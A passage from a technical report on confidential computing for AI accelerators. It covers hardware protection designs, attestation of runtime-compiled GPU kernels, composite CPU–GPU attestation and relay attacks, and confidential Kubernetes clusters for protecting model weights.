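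All this puts more code in sensitive places. According to the survey, ACAI added about 1,600 lines to the monitor, where a mistake could compromise the whole machine. ACAI also slows workloads by an average of 43.5% on a GPU and 12.1% on an FPGA, compared with no protection on either the CPU or the accelerator. These are estimates from a simulator and an older Arm board, because no CPU with the necessary features was available, and they don't show how fast TDISP will be on finished products. ACAI works only with accelerators that support IDE and have their own security features, so it can't protect older GPUs that lack them.

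### Protection inside the accelerator

Unlike all the designs so far, Graphcore's ITX requires no trust in any part of the host, and it can work with a CPU that has no TEE. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes how Microsoft and Graphcore added ITX to the GC200, an AI chip with 1,472 small cores and about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory.

1. The compiler turns the job into a complete program ahead of time. The program fixes every calculation and every transfer, including those to and from the host.
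2. A root of trust on the accelerator's board sets up an isolated mode in which the host can no longer change the chip's settings. It then signs a report about the chip and the job.
3. The owners of the model and the data check this report and release their keys to the accelerator.
4. The host delivers encrypted code and data. Engines on the chip decrypt them on arrival, at the full speed of the PCIe link, and encrypt the results before they leave.

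The first step makes this approach hard to copy. On a GPU, the driver and runtime on the host decide what happens next throughout the job, so the user must trust them to get it right. The GC200's compiler makes those decisions beforehand, so the host does little except move encrypted blocks. A malicious host therefore cannot rearrange authorised operations to leak data, which is the composition attack that Thiergart and colleagues warned about. To get the same guarantee on a GPU, engineers would have to change how the GPU takes its instructions.

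ITX took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by less than 5%. Training with it was up to 17 times faster than on CPUs protected by AMD SEV-SNP. But Vaswani and colleagues call ITX experimental and say that much work remains before it could become a product. Its root of trust is a separate chip on the board, and the links between accelerators are unencrypted, so a physical attacker could target either. The unencrypted links matter for large models, whose weights can exceed one chip's memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes, which would fill the on-chip memory of at least 16 GC200s.

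According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Huawei's GuardAIn also needs no TEE on the CPU, and the Ascend 910A's own task scheduler controls the protected environment. Wang and colleagues build on GuardAIn to propose a way to attest a whole AI task. The model owner and the data owner each have their own keys and open separate secure sessions with the accelerator. They encrypt the programs and protect the order in which the programs must run, which also guards against composition attacks.

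With either design, the user still has to trust the accelerator's maker and firmware. Neither design can protect a chip without the necessary built-in hardware, and a pool of accelerators from different makers would need a separate design for each maker.

### Choosing among the four

| Where the protection sits | What the user must trust, besides the accelerator's maker | New hardware | What it leaves out |
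|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe standards | CPU and its security manager; driver in the virtual machine | CPU, root port and accelerator | Older accelerators and those in other machines |
| Separate controller | CPU's TEE; driver; controller and sealed chassis | Controller and chassis | Direct links between accelerators; in ccAI, non-PCIe connectors |
| Trusted host software | CPU; its most privileged software; driver | None for Cronus beyond a suitable Arm CPU and a key in each accelerator; CPU and link support for ACAI | Most Intel and AMD servers |
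| Inside the accelerator | Nothing on the host | Accelerator | Every chip without the feature |

A model owner can work through these options in a fixed order, stopping at the first that fits.

1. If the owner cannot trust the host's CPU, or the CPU has no TEE, use only accelerators that protect themselves, and accept a smaller pool.
2. If the CPU and the accelerator both support TDISP, use it. It asks for the least special engineering and does not need a staging buffer.
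3. If the accelerator is an older PCIe card, put it behind a controller, provided that the owner is willing to trust firmware that nobody has verified.
4. If nobody can install a controller, use trusted host software, but only on a suitable CPU and against attackers who have no physical access.
5. If none of these fits, keep the weights off that accelerator.

The hospital in the earlier example could apply this rule to accelerators of make B, which have no TEE. If they are PCIe cards, a controller would encrypt the link that the fallback leaves unencrypted. The hospital would then receive evidence signed by the controller, but make B's firmware would still be unverified. The cloud company would also install the controllers, and its administrators are among the people the hospital wants to keep out. The hospital should therefore require each controller's certificate to come from an independent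 maker, and write a separate rule for accelerators behind a controller so that its verifier doesn't treat them as equal to make A.

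## Measuring software that is compiled for many chips

No matter how well a machine isolates an accelerator, a remote user needs measurements to know which program is running on it. But much of the accelerator's code may not exist yet when the machine records these measurements.

### Three ways to compile a model

JAX, Google's framework, does most of its compiling while the program runs. When the program first calls a function, JAX translates it into StableHLO, and XLA compiles that for the chip. Theodoridis, Hofer and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenXLA and JAX* that AMD's GPUs now have the same features in this stack as other chips. XLA compiles some operations through Triton and LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, and uses AMD's own libraries for others, depending on which is faster. AMD supplies its PJRT plugin as two packages, the compiled library and a Python wrapper that JAX looks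 for when it starts. AMD can update the library without waiting for a new version of JAX, so two machines with the same JAX version may have different compilers.

IREE, another open-source compiler, does most of its work before the model runs. A developer can import a model in ONNX, a common file format, and compile it into a single file that contains binaries for the chip and the logic that schedules them. IREE's *Deployment configurations* lists the type of binary for each kind of hardware. AMD GPUs get machine code, while Nvidia GPUs get PTX, which Nvidia's software still has to translate. How much compilation remains after the file is built therefore depends on the chip.

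Triton, which XLA uses to generate code, also works on its own. Developers write kernels in a Python-like language, and Triton compiles each kernel when the program first needs it. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) lists the files Triton produces for a simple kernel on an AMD GPU: two in Triton's own intermediate representations, one in LLVM's, one in assembly language, a finished binary and two metadata files. Triton saves them all in a cache folder and looks there before compiling the kernel again.

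| Stack, with default settings | Exists before launch | Appears while the program runs |
|---|---|---|
| JAX with XLA | Python code, weights, plugin, vendor's libraries and driver | StableHLO text, tuning choices, kernels |
| IREE on AMD GPUs | Weights, machine code, runtime, driver | Normally no new kernels |
| IREE on Nvidia GPUs | Weights, PTX, runtime, driver | Machine code |
| Triton | Python code, compiler, driver | All intermediate versions, finished binary, cache files |

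### What a launch measurement misses

A confidential virtual machine can measure everything in its startup image, including XLA and the model's source code, but XLA then compiles kernels that no hash in the evidence covers. This isn't dangerous in itself, because both the compiler and the source code were measured. But the verifier cannot predict which kernels will result, because XLA times several candidates for each major operation on the GPU and keeps the fastest. OpenXLA warns that small changes in the chip's temperature or clock speed can change which candidate is fastest, so compiling the same program twice can produce different binaries, and even slightly different numerical results.

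Downloaded code is a bigger problem because it comes from outside the measured image. For example, r-xla, a project that connects the R programming language to PJRT, downloads the plugin for a chip when a program first needs it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, now distributes compiled kernels in a similar way. Red Hat's *What GPU kernels mean for your distributed inference* (2026) describes an image that contains PyTorch and a small download tool, but not the kernel. If the download fails, the program uses an ordinary PyTorch version of the same operation. The GPU can therefore run either version under the same measurement. Like the measurement, a security scan that approves the image doesn't cover the kernel.

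Caches can also let in unmeasured code. Triton matches a cached kernel to the function and its arguments but does not check whether anyone has altered the file. Red Hat is unsure whether an attacker could fully exploit this but expects that tampering could at least cause crashes and corruption. The risk is greatest when the cache is outside the virtual machine. JAX's *Persistent compilation cache* explains how to keep compiled programs in a Google Cloud storage bucket. If the operator controls the storage and nothing authenticates the files, the operator could supply machine code to a program without changing its measurement. This is probably the most serious gap, because the operator is the main adversary.

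A program may not use the settings in a measured tuning file. FlashInfer uses tuning results from the current process over any loaded from a file. If the tuning file for FlyDSL, an AMD tool for writing kernels, is missing or doesn't match the hardware, FlyDSL uses a default or searches for a new setting, according to AMD's *Offline autotune configs*. This makes the software more reliable, but it means a hash of the tuning file doesn't prove which settings the program used.

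### Closing the gaps

The simplest remedy is to compile every kernel before launch and put the results in the measured image. On Nvidia GPUs, this means shipping machine code instead of PTX. XLA can compile for a GPU that isn't present, but according to OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling*, the developer must then turn off tuning or load saved tuning results. This approach requires a separate build for each chip, and AMD's standard JAX packages alone cover nine GPU architectures. A service without a build for the available chip cannot start, while compiling at run time would only slow the start.

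*AEG* (Jiang and Kirincich, 2026) takes this approach to an extreme on a small AMD accelerator. Its tools turn a model into a list of register writes and data transfers, which a small generic program plays back without an operating system. This leaves far less software to trust, but the program's hash doesn't identify the model, because the instructions are now data, so a verifier would also have to measure the list. The prototype protects incoming messages only with CRC-32, a checksum that catches accidental errors but can easily be recomputed by an attacker.

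Signing kernels keeps more flexibility. Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) describes a tool that packs compiled kernels into a container image, which the developer signs. Other machines can check the signature and load the kernels without compiling them again. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B on a server with two AMD GPUs, this cut startup time from 112 seconds to 62.

Another experimental Red Hat tool adds a signature check to Triton's cache. The developer runs the program on a small scale, tests the resulting kernels, copies them to a separate folder and signs them. When Red Hat replaced one of the files with random data, the program stopped with an error. However, Triton cannot sign a kernel while compiling it, because the files contain their own location and moving them invalidates the signature. PyTorch and vLLM also keep their own copies of Triton's kernels, and later loads from those copies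 bypass the check.

The key used to check the signatures has to be part of the measured image, or an attacker could replace it. Red Hat's example lets Triton compile a new kernel if it finds no signed one, so an attacker could force the program to run unsigned code by deleting the signed files. A stricter setup would refuse to run, but this would cause an outage whenever a new model or input needs a kernel that nobody has signed. Similarly, r-xla has a setting that forbids downloads and another that names a local plugin file.

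XLA can also keep its tuning choices fixed. The developer tunes once, saves the results and sets XLA to stop if any result is missing. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* warns that users must check for themselves that the saved results belong to the right version of XLA. Turning tuning off is simpler, but the kernels may be slower. A stricter setting also makes each run repeatable, but disables some optimisations, and compilation fails if an operation has no repeatable version.

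If the program must compile while running, it can measure the compiler and everything the compiler uses. The compiled result is *B* = *C*(*P*, *F*, *T*, *D*), where *C* is the compiler with its libraries, *P* the program, *F* the settings, *T* the saved tuning choices and *D* the description of the chip. If *C* always produces the same output from the same inputs, signed hashes of these five things identify *B*, even if nobody has seen *B* before. This keeps the list of reference values short. However, the whole compiler stays in the trusted computing base, and an unrecorded input, such as an environment variable, can change the result.

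The program can instead measure each new kernel just before loading it. Intel TDX has registers for such late measurements. If the register holds *r* and the new kernel has hash *h*, the register's next value is a hash of *r* and *h* together. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so later code cannot remove an entry. The verifier also needs the ordered list of kernels, because a different order gives a different final value. The main drawback is that a key server that releases the weights at startup can detect a bad kernel only afterwards, so the program should compile its kernels first and attest again before it receives any secrets.

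### Accepting several binaries as one model

The developer in the earlier example had up to 24 compiled forms of one model. A verifier can keep a release list that links each accepted hash to a model, a version and a type of chip. It could then report "diagnostic model, release 12, make A" to the hospital's key server. The server needs only one rule for release 12, and it can still refuse make B. If one build has a flaw, the owner removes its entry and the other builds keep working. But the hospital needs reason to believe that all the entries come from the same source code.

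Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, which would let the hospital ask an independent expert to rebuild release 12 and compare the hashes. A match proves that the binary corresponds to the source code and tools. XLA for AMD GPUs has become easier to reproduce. Its build used to depend on the version of the Clang compiler on the developer's machine, which Theodoridis and colleagues call the biggest reproducibility hazard for people who package the software. The build now uses its own fixed copy of LLVM, but people still need the saved tuning choices to reproduce the kernels that XLA generates. Outsiders cannot rebuild closed-source parts such as CUDA.

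An attested build machine can help when a build isn't reproducible. The owner compiles the model inside a TEE, which signs hashes of the source code, the tools and the finished binary. The hospital then has evidence that this binary came from that source code, even if tuning would produce a different binary next time. This applies claim 5, that an output came from a particular run, to a compiler. The evidence depends on trusting the TEE's maker and the software that controls the build. The build machine may need the target accelerator for tuning, and unless the TEE protects that accelerator too, the operator could influence which kernel the tuning selects.

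A public log of releases guards against the owner or an intruder preparing a special binary for one customer. The log's operator can add entries but is not supposed to change or delete them, and publishes a short hash that depends on every entry so far. If verifiers accept only logged binaries, a special binary must also be in the log, where others can find it. Users also need to compare their copies of the hash, in case the operator shows different logs to different people. A log entry shows only that someone published a release, which may still be unsafe. Apple also publishes the binaries for its Private Cloud Compute service so that outsiders can inspect them.

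Cosign, the signing tool in Red Hat's example, uses such a log. After the signer logs in through GitHub, Google or Microsoft, Cosign creates a temporary key, signs the image and adds a public entry to the log. Developers therefore do not have to protect a permanent key, but someone who took over a developer's account could probably sign a malicious kernel. The entry may also include the signer's email address, which nobody can remove later.

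None of the three methods proves that the compiler is correct. If a bug or back door in the compiler turns a valid program into a faulty kernel, every honest rebuild will contain the same fault, the build machine will sign it and the log will list it. In the year to June 2026, for example, AMD's developers fixed a bug in Pallas, JAX's system for writing kernels, that let different parts of a GPU program write to memory in the wrong order.

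### How much software the hashes cover

The NDSS survey by Wang and colleagues counts about 10 million lines of code in AMD's ROCm software, mainly compilers and runtime software, in addition to the operating-system drivers (1.4 million lines for Nvidia, 5.0 million for AMD). It has no figure for CUDA or Huawei's Ascend software because both are closed-source.

The total size of Nvidia's software is unknown, and AMD's driver includes many automatically generated lists of hardware registers, so these numbers don't show that Nvidia's software is safer. The more useful comparison is within Nvidia's driver, where only 9,612 lines, or about 0.7% of the driver's code, are specifically for confidential computing. An auditor could read that much, but a bug in the other 99.3% could also expose the weights, since the whole driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine.

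A hash can identify 15 million lines of code exactly, even if nobody has read them all. The owner of a mixed pool can at least avoid putting every vendor's software into one image. A machine with Nvidia GPUs does not need ROCm, and leaving it out removes 10 million lines from that machine's trusted computing base. The owner must then build, sign and list a separate image for each vendor.

### Evidence about what the accelerator ran

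All these measurements cover code before it runs, but some researchers have tried to produce evidence about the execution itself. Graviton, a GPU design from 2018, authenticates each command from the host, such as an instruction to copy memory. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for AI models, because each layer depends on the one before, and signing single commands leaves room for composition attacks. Their proposal, task attestation, also protects the order of the programs. But someone has to know the right order in advance, which is difficult if the runtime selects programs during execution, and each chip's build would need its own sequence.

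*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026) goes further and records the path that a program takes through its own code. The researchers, most of whom work at Nvidia, designed it for robots and other small devices, where an attacker might take control of a program by feeding it malicious sensor data.

1. Before deployment, the developer makes a map of the permitted jumps in the CPU program and in each GPU kernel. For every place where the CPU program launches a kernel, a policy gives the permitted kernel and the number of threads it may use.
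2. When the program launches a kernel, WarpGuard hashes the kernel and records the hash, the thread settings, a counter and the place in the CPU program that made the launch.
3. While the kernel runs, added code records its path. An Nvidia GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group normally execute the same instruction together. One thread can therefore keep the record for the whole group, which makes the record up to 32 times smaller.
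4. A verifier compares the CPU's path, the launches and the GPU's path with the maps and policies.

WarpGuard's launch policy addresses a weakness in ordinary lists of accepted hashes. An attacker could replace a robot's obstacle detector with another model on the list that nearly always reports a clear path, and a verifier that checks only hashes would accept it. The policy specifies which model belongs at that point in the program. The same idea would suit a portable service that stores several precisions of a model.

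To test the GPU part, the researchers reproduced a published attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer. A kernel was supposed to call a function that adds 1 to a number. The attack overflowed a buffer and sent the kernel to another function that adds 10. Both functions were in the genuine kernel, so a hash taken before launch would have matched. WarpGuard detected the attack because the map had no jump between the two functions. The researchers did not test attacks that swap kernels or change the thread settings, but they explain why the design should detect them.

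Across eight image-processing models, recording each function call reduced throughput by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9, and recording every block of instructions reduced it by a factor of 15.5 to 120. In the same study's other benchmarks, most of the overhead came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, since inserting code that did nothing slowed the programs almost as much. Hardware tracing on CPUs can add less than 5% overhead, but Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

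Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge the prototype's limits. It collects the CPU's path but doesn't check it, and a person has to compare the launches with the policy by hand. The kernel hash uses FNV-1a-64, which is fast but not cryptographic, so an attacker could construct a different kernel with the same hash. The hash is also described inconsistently. In one passage it covers every byte of each instruction, but the implementation covers only the instruction's position and type, so it might miss a changed constant. An attacker who controls a kernel may also be able to erase the record, because the record is in GPU memory that the kernel can write to.

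Two of WarpGuard's limits matter especially for portable AI services. It trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA, so it cannot detect an attack that starts in any of them. It also cannot handle kernels that a framework compiles at run time, because nobody can map their jumps in advance. This rules out JAX and Triton with their default settings, but not a service that compiles everything before launch.

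Even the lighter form of recording would slow a language model far more than confidential mode does on a well-configured server. For now, an operator who needs evidence about execution would do better to fix the order of the kernels when compiling the model and have the accelerator enforce it, as Graphcore's ITX did. GPUs would need hardware changes to do the same.

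## Combining evidence from CPUs and accelerators

A server that runs one confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs produces nine pieces of evidence. The CPU's maker vouches for one and the GPUs' maker for the other eight, but the model owner's key server has to decide once whether to release the key to the weights. Composite attestation combines the nine pieces to reach that decision, but it can go wrong even when every signature is valid.

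### The procedure, step by step

These steps use Intel TDX with Nvidia GPUs, which is the best documented pairing. As in the earlier single-device exchange, *n* is the nonce and *p* is the public key that the program generates inside the TEE.

1. Issue a fresh random number. The key server sends *n* and opens a session with the virtual machine.
2. Collect the evidence, starting with the accelerators. The program passes *n* to each GPU through the driver and gets back eight signed reports. It hashes *n*, *p* and the eight reports together and puts the hash in a 64-byte field that TDX reserves for the virtual machine's own data. The CPU's signed report, which Intel calls a quote, then covers the GPU reports as well.
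3. Check certificates and revocation. The quote's chain ends at Intel's root certificate. Each GPU's chain has five certificates, and Gu and colleagues found that the GPU supplies two of them and the driver supplies three. The verifier also checks whether Intel or Nvidia has revoked any certificate, because a thief can make valid signatures with a stolen key.
4. Compare reference values. The verifier compares the measurements of the virtual machine, the CPU's security software and each GPU with known-good ones.
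5. Check the binding. The verifier recomputes the hash from step 2, compares it with the field in the quote, and looks for *n* in every GPU report.
6. Apply the policy. The owner's rules determine whether this combination of hardware, firmware and software may have this key.
7. Release the key to the attested session. The key server encrypts the key under *p*, so only the program that took part in step 2 can read it.

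Step 4 is much easier for the GPUs than for the CPU, because Nvidia publishes the GPUs' reference values. For the virtual machine, owners have to work out most of the values themselves. CENSUS, an outside security company, tested this pairing on Google Cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). It predicted the measurement of its Linux kernel exactly and could also reproduce the measurement of the virtual firmware, although part of the firmware's source code remains closed. It did not predict the register that covers firmware settings, because that register's value is harder to reproduce.

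A comparison can fail without an attack. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a known fault that makes one GPU measurement fail to match. Stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again clears the fault, but rebooting from inside the machine does not. It would be safer for the key server to refuse and wait for the restart than for an operator to exempt that measurement from the check.

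### A draft format for one pairing on one cloud

The verifier and the key server may belong to different organisations, so they need a common format for the verdict. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are writing one. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed token for Intel TDX virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Version 02, dated July 2026, is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it covers no other CPU, accelerator or cloud.

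| Part of the token | Main claims |
|---|---|
| Whole token | Issuer, validity period, overall status, whether all components are bound to each other |
| Intel TDX | Measurements of Intel's TDX module and the virtual machine, debug setting, the 64-byte field, an identifier for the physical machine, patch status |
| Guest system | Secure boot and debug settings, operating system, keys for delivering secrets, Microsoft's compliance verdict |
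| Each GPU | Signature, certificates and revocation, nonce match, result of comparison with reference values, purpose of the report, GPU model |

For each component, the token separates the values the device reported from the verifier's conclusions about them, so a relying party can apply stricter rules than the verifier did. A GPU can produce reports for the data centre's own checks as well as for a customer's virtual machine, and the GPU's "purpose" claim stops someone from using one kind in place of the other.

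Under the draft, the relying party releases secrets only if every component is trusted and bound to the rest. The hardware must also stay the same for the life of the virtual machine, so adding a GPU requires a new attestation. A more restrictive assumption is that GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink, which rules out tensor parallelism, the usual way of splitting a large model. This assumption is out of date for Blackwell GPUs, which can encrypt those links. Asad and Grunseid describe checking a system that does this with a TDX quote and a GPU report.

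The draft's sample token shows why a key server should check more than the overall status. That status is "affirming", which is a pass, but other fields show three problems. The Intel platform's patch status is "OutOfDate", with two security advisories against it. The verifier found no reference values for two of the four groups of GPU measurements. The GPU's model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while the reference values are for GB100, a Blackwell chip. All three may be careless placeholders in an example.

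The sample token also lasts eight hours, compared with five minutes for a similar sample in Intel's documentation. The longer a token lasts, the more the key server relies on the draft's assumption that nothing changes.

A second draft, *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), may prove more useful for a mixed fleet because it proposes a common format for the evidence itself. The format can carry the measurements, certificates and signed responses of any PCIe device that supports SPDM, and it works with Intel, AMD and Arm CPUs. A verifier would still need each maker's root certificate and reference values, but it could read every device's evidence with the same code.

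Their format also includes entries for older devices that cannot sign anything. Such a device's entry needs only a vendor number and a device number, copied from its PCIe configuration. This lets an owner keep using old accelerators while replacing them, but the numbers don't prove that the device is genuine, so a policy should treat the numbers as an inventory entry.

### Whose verdict the user accepts

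Nvidia's public verification service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, compares GPU evidence with Nvidia's reference values. Anyone who relies on it trusts Nvidia to make the chip, publish the correct measurements, revoke compromised keys and report the result honestly. The service checks only the GPUs, so someone else has to check the virtual machine that controls them.

Intel Trust Authority returns one token covering both the CPU and the GPUs. According to Intel (2026), the service verifies the TDX quote and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia. It then checks the certificate on Nvidia's reply and includes the reply in its own signed token. The user therefore trusts Intel for the verdict on the CPU and for combining the two verdicts, and still trusts Nvidia for everything about the GPUs. As in the Confidential Space example, the cloud company produces neither verdict, but Intel and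 Nvidia each verify their own products.

One request can cover up to eight GPUs. In one of Intel's examples, the first GPU passes, the second has firmware and driver measurements that don't match, and the overall result is a failure. The token gives details for each GPU, so the operator can take the faulty one out of service.

This arrangement also makes Intel's service depend on Nvidia's. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel offers a local GPU verifier that doesn't call Nvidia's attestation service, but the verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

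The owner can also run a verifier such as Trustee, which is open source and comes from Confidential Containers, a project for running containers inside TEEs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee's three parts: a key broker that communicates with the client, a service that checks evidence, and a store of reference values. By default, Trustee releases nothing to a client without valid evidence. Red Hat's version checks the CPU's evidence itself but by default sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and the owner doesn't need to supply any GPU reference values.

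| Verifier | Who checks the CPU | Who checks the GPUs | Source of GPU reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's service alone | Nobody | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Intel Trust Authority with the local GPU verifier | Intel | Intel | Nvidia |
| Trustee run by the owner, Red Hat's defaults | The owner | Nvidia | Nvidia |

The last column is the same whichever service the owner picks. An owner who runs a verifier no longer has to trust Intel's service, but only Nvidia can provide the expected measurements for its firmware. Adding accelerators from other makers will require a verifier and a source of reference values for each, and none of these services offers either.

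CENSUS warns that a verification service is one more thing to trust, and recommends that clients check the nonce and the measurements themselves. A key server can do this with little work because it already has the *n* it sent and the identity of the expected software, and the token contains enough detail to check both.

### Two valid reports from two machines

Suppose a cloud administrator controls the connection between an uncompromised virtual machine and its accelerator, which has malicious firmware. Another machine has an accelerator of the same model with unmodified firmware. When the virtual machine requests evidence, the administrator forwards the request to that second accelerator and returns its signed report. The report contains the right nonce and matches every reference value, so the key server releases the key. The administrator then directs the weights to the accelerator with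 the malicious firmware.

This is a relay attack, and a shared random number *n* does not stop it. If the CPU's quote and the accelerator's report both contain *n*, both devices signed after the key server chose it, so neither document is an old recording. But *n* is not secret, and anyone can forward it to another building in milliseconds. Finding *n* in both documents therefore doesn't prove that the two devices are in the same machine or that the weights will go to the accelerator that signed.

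Putting the accelerator's report inside the CPU's quote, as in step 2, proves that the measured software in the virtual machine received the report. This is not enough, because the software could have received it through the administrator's relay. The two services differ on this step. In Red Hat's sample token, the GPU evidence appears among the data attached to the CPU's evidence, which suggests that the CPU's signature covers it. In Intel's sample, the corresponding data are a nonce and a public key. Intel describes the two sets of evidence as independent and allows the GPU to be in a remote server.

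An encrypted session with the accelerator that signed the attestation report defeats the relay. If the driver agrees on session keys with the device whose certificate it has checked, the administrator can still forward the messages, but the malicious accelerator cannot decrypt the weights. Nvidia's driver sets up such a session using SPDM. The key server cannot see this session, so it has to rely on the CPU's quote covering the driver, the driver holding the session keys, and the session ending in the attested GPU. Google Cloud accordingly calls the official driver the root of trust for GPU attestation, and tells customers to turn on secure boot so that only signed drivers load. If a key server checks the GPU carefully but accepts any software in the virtual machine, it has no assurance that the driver set up the session correctly.

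With TDISP, the PCIe standard for attaching devices to confidential virtual machines, the CPU's security manager and the link hardware would do that job instead of a large driver. A device produces a TDISP interface report only after locking its configuration against the host, and the format from Poirier and colleagues has a field for that report. A remote verifier could then see that the device was locked when it reported, but would still have to trust the CPU's security manager to have set up the link's encryption keys with the same device.

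Kostal and colleagues include a claim for whether all components are "provably bound", with the possible values true, false and unknown. But the claim is optional, and they do not specify how a verifier should determine its value. Two verifiers could both report "true" after quite different tests. An owner who relies on this claim should ask the verifier's operator what it checks.

Other researchers have built stronger bindings, though not yet for GPUs. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) aim to prove that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular company's data centre. An ordinary certificate chain cannot show this, and physical attacks such as TEE.fail have extracted attestation keys. They combine the CPU's quote with evidence from a TPM, a security chip that records what a server loads at startup. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres.

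In what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack, an attacker could run the virtual machine at home and relay the TPM requests to a server in the data centre. Some measurements appear in both the CPU's and the TPM's reports, so comparing them would catch a careless attacker, but not one who reproduced the same measurements on both machines. For rented physical servers, they propose that the virtual machine put a hash of the TPM-backed signing key in the CPU's quote, and that the server's TPM make that key usable only with the measured host software. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the cloud company runs a software TPM and issues its certificates, so the binding depends on the company's honesty.

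*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret that never leaves the machine. Two protected programs on the same Intel processor, signed by the same developer, can derive the same key from the hardware. A program on another machine derives a different key, so relayed evidence fails the check. A CPU and a GPU from different makers have no shared secret from the factory, so they have to create one through a key exchange, which SPDM provides.

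A simpler precaution is to keep an inventory of which GPUs belong to which server and reject any other pairing. An owner could do this with Intel's sample tokens, which identify the physical CPU platform and every GPU. This works best for dedicated machines, because in a public cloud the inventory would probably come from the provider, whose own administrators are under suspicion.

### Clusters that move work between machines

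Operators of large services seldom choose machines by hand. Most use Kubernetes, which groups packaged programs, called containers, into units called pods and places the pods on a cluster's machines. The control plane, which makes these decisions, often belongs to the cloud company. In the hospital example, the control plane is the scheduler that the hospital should not have to trust.

Confidential Containers puts each pod in its own confidential virtual machine. In Red Hat's account, a small agent starts with the virtual machine and requests a secret. Trustee replies with a challenge, and the agent returns the CPU's evidence as the primary evidence, with the GPU's attached. Trustee applies one policy to the CPU and another to the GPU. Under a third policy, it releases the secret only if both pass. The secret can be a key for decrypting the container itself, in which case the operator never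 sees the program.

A cluster running Red Hat's product can use AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, but not both, and each confidential pod can have only one GPU. An owner with both kinds of CPU therefore needs two clusters, and a model that needs several GPUs doesn't fit in a confidential pod.

*C8s*, a design by Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) of Confidential.ai, allows more varied clusters, which can mix AMD with Intel machines and confidential machines with ordinary ones. The owner can draw the protected boundary around each pod or a whole machine. A pod-level boundary isolates customers from each other in hardware, but each pod needs its own GPU or GPU partition. With a machine-level boundary, pods can share GPUs, but only the operating system separates them.

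A central service running in a TEE checks each pod's evidence and issues the pod a certificate. Pods accept connections only from other pods with such certificates. Before releasing a key, the service requires an accepted virtual machine with recent enough firmware, an accepted container, and a rule that allows this combination to have that key. In the recommended mode, the customer's own server checks the evidence again and encrypts the key for the pod, so the central service cannot read the key.

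The control plane can still refuse to run a pod, but if it places one on an unsuitable machine, the pod gets no certificate or key. C8s can mix CPUs and boundaries freely, but the only accelerators it can attest are Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode.

A Kubernetes administrator can undermine this evidence by running commands with full privileges inside a confidential virtual machine, which is normally possible without changing the startup measurement (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). Their system, EnclaveX, therefore attests the virtual machine and GPU first, then measures the AI application separately. It releases keys only to that application and disables memory dumps in the virtual machine. Owners who use other designs should check whether the measured configuration stops administrators from running commands inside the virtual machine.

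When Kubernetes moves a pod, it starts a new virtual machine on the new host. That machine generates a new *p* and has different devices, so the old evidence can't be reused and the whole procedure has to run again. The key server should not accept a token from the old host. If the new host has a different make of accelerator, the pod also needs a different build of the model and different reference values, which the operator can prepare in advance. Live migration, which moves a running virtual machine without restarting it, is harder still, and Poirier and colleagues leave it out because SPDM does not yet address it.

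Updates need a particular order. The owner adds the new measurement to the accepted list, the operator updates the machines, and the owner then removes the old measurement. If the operator updates first, healthy machines fail attestation. Removing the old measurement prevents the attack described earlier, which uses an old loader.

C8s handles removal through certificates that last only hours. A pod has to attest again to renew its certificate. If its firmware has become too old or the owner has withdrawn its measurement, the renewal fails, and the other pods stop accepting its connections when the old certificate expires. The weights are still in the pod's memory, however. After a serious flaw, the operator also has to shut the pod down, and the owner may need to assume that the weights have leaked.

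### A policy for 36 combinations

Suppose the software company in the hospital example accepts two CPU platforms and three accelerator families. For each family, it accepts three firmware versions, two drivers and one build of the model. If each component has its own measurement, the verifier needs 2 + 3 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 20 reference values. These components can form 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 36 complete configurations.

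A verifier that checks each component against its own list accepts all 36 combinations, whether or not anyone has tested them. The company might then learn that in one family, firmware 2 fails to clear memory properly when it runs with driver 1, though each is safe in other pairings. Separate checks would still accept this pair on either CPU platform, because the firmware and the driver are each on an accepted list.

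| Response | Entries in the policy | Configurations accepted | Safe ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the separate lists | 20 | 36, including 2 bad ones | 0 |
| Remove driver 1 for that family | 19 | 30 | 4 |
| Remove firmware 2 for that family | 19 | 32 | 2 |
| Keep the lists and forbid the pair | 21 | 34 | 0 |
| List every approved configuration | 34 | 34 | 0 |

Forbidding the pair is the quickest fix, but it protects only against combinations already known to be bad. For valuable weights, a list of approved configurations is better because it rejects untested ones by default, though it takes more work to maintain. One new driver for one family adds one reference value but six configurations to test (two CPU platforms times three firmware versions). A third CPU platform adds one reference value and 18 configurations.

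Servers with several accelerators make this worse. If each of eight GPUs can have any of three firmware versions, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements for one driver and one CPU platform. Requiring all eight GPUs to run the same version reduces that to three.

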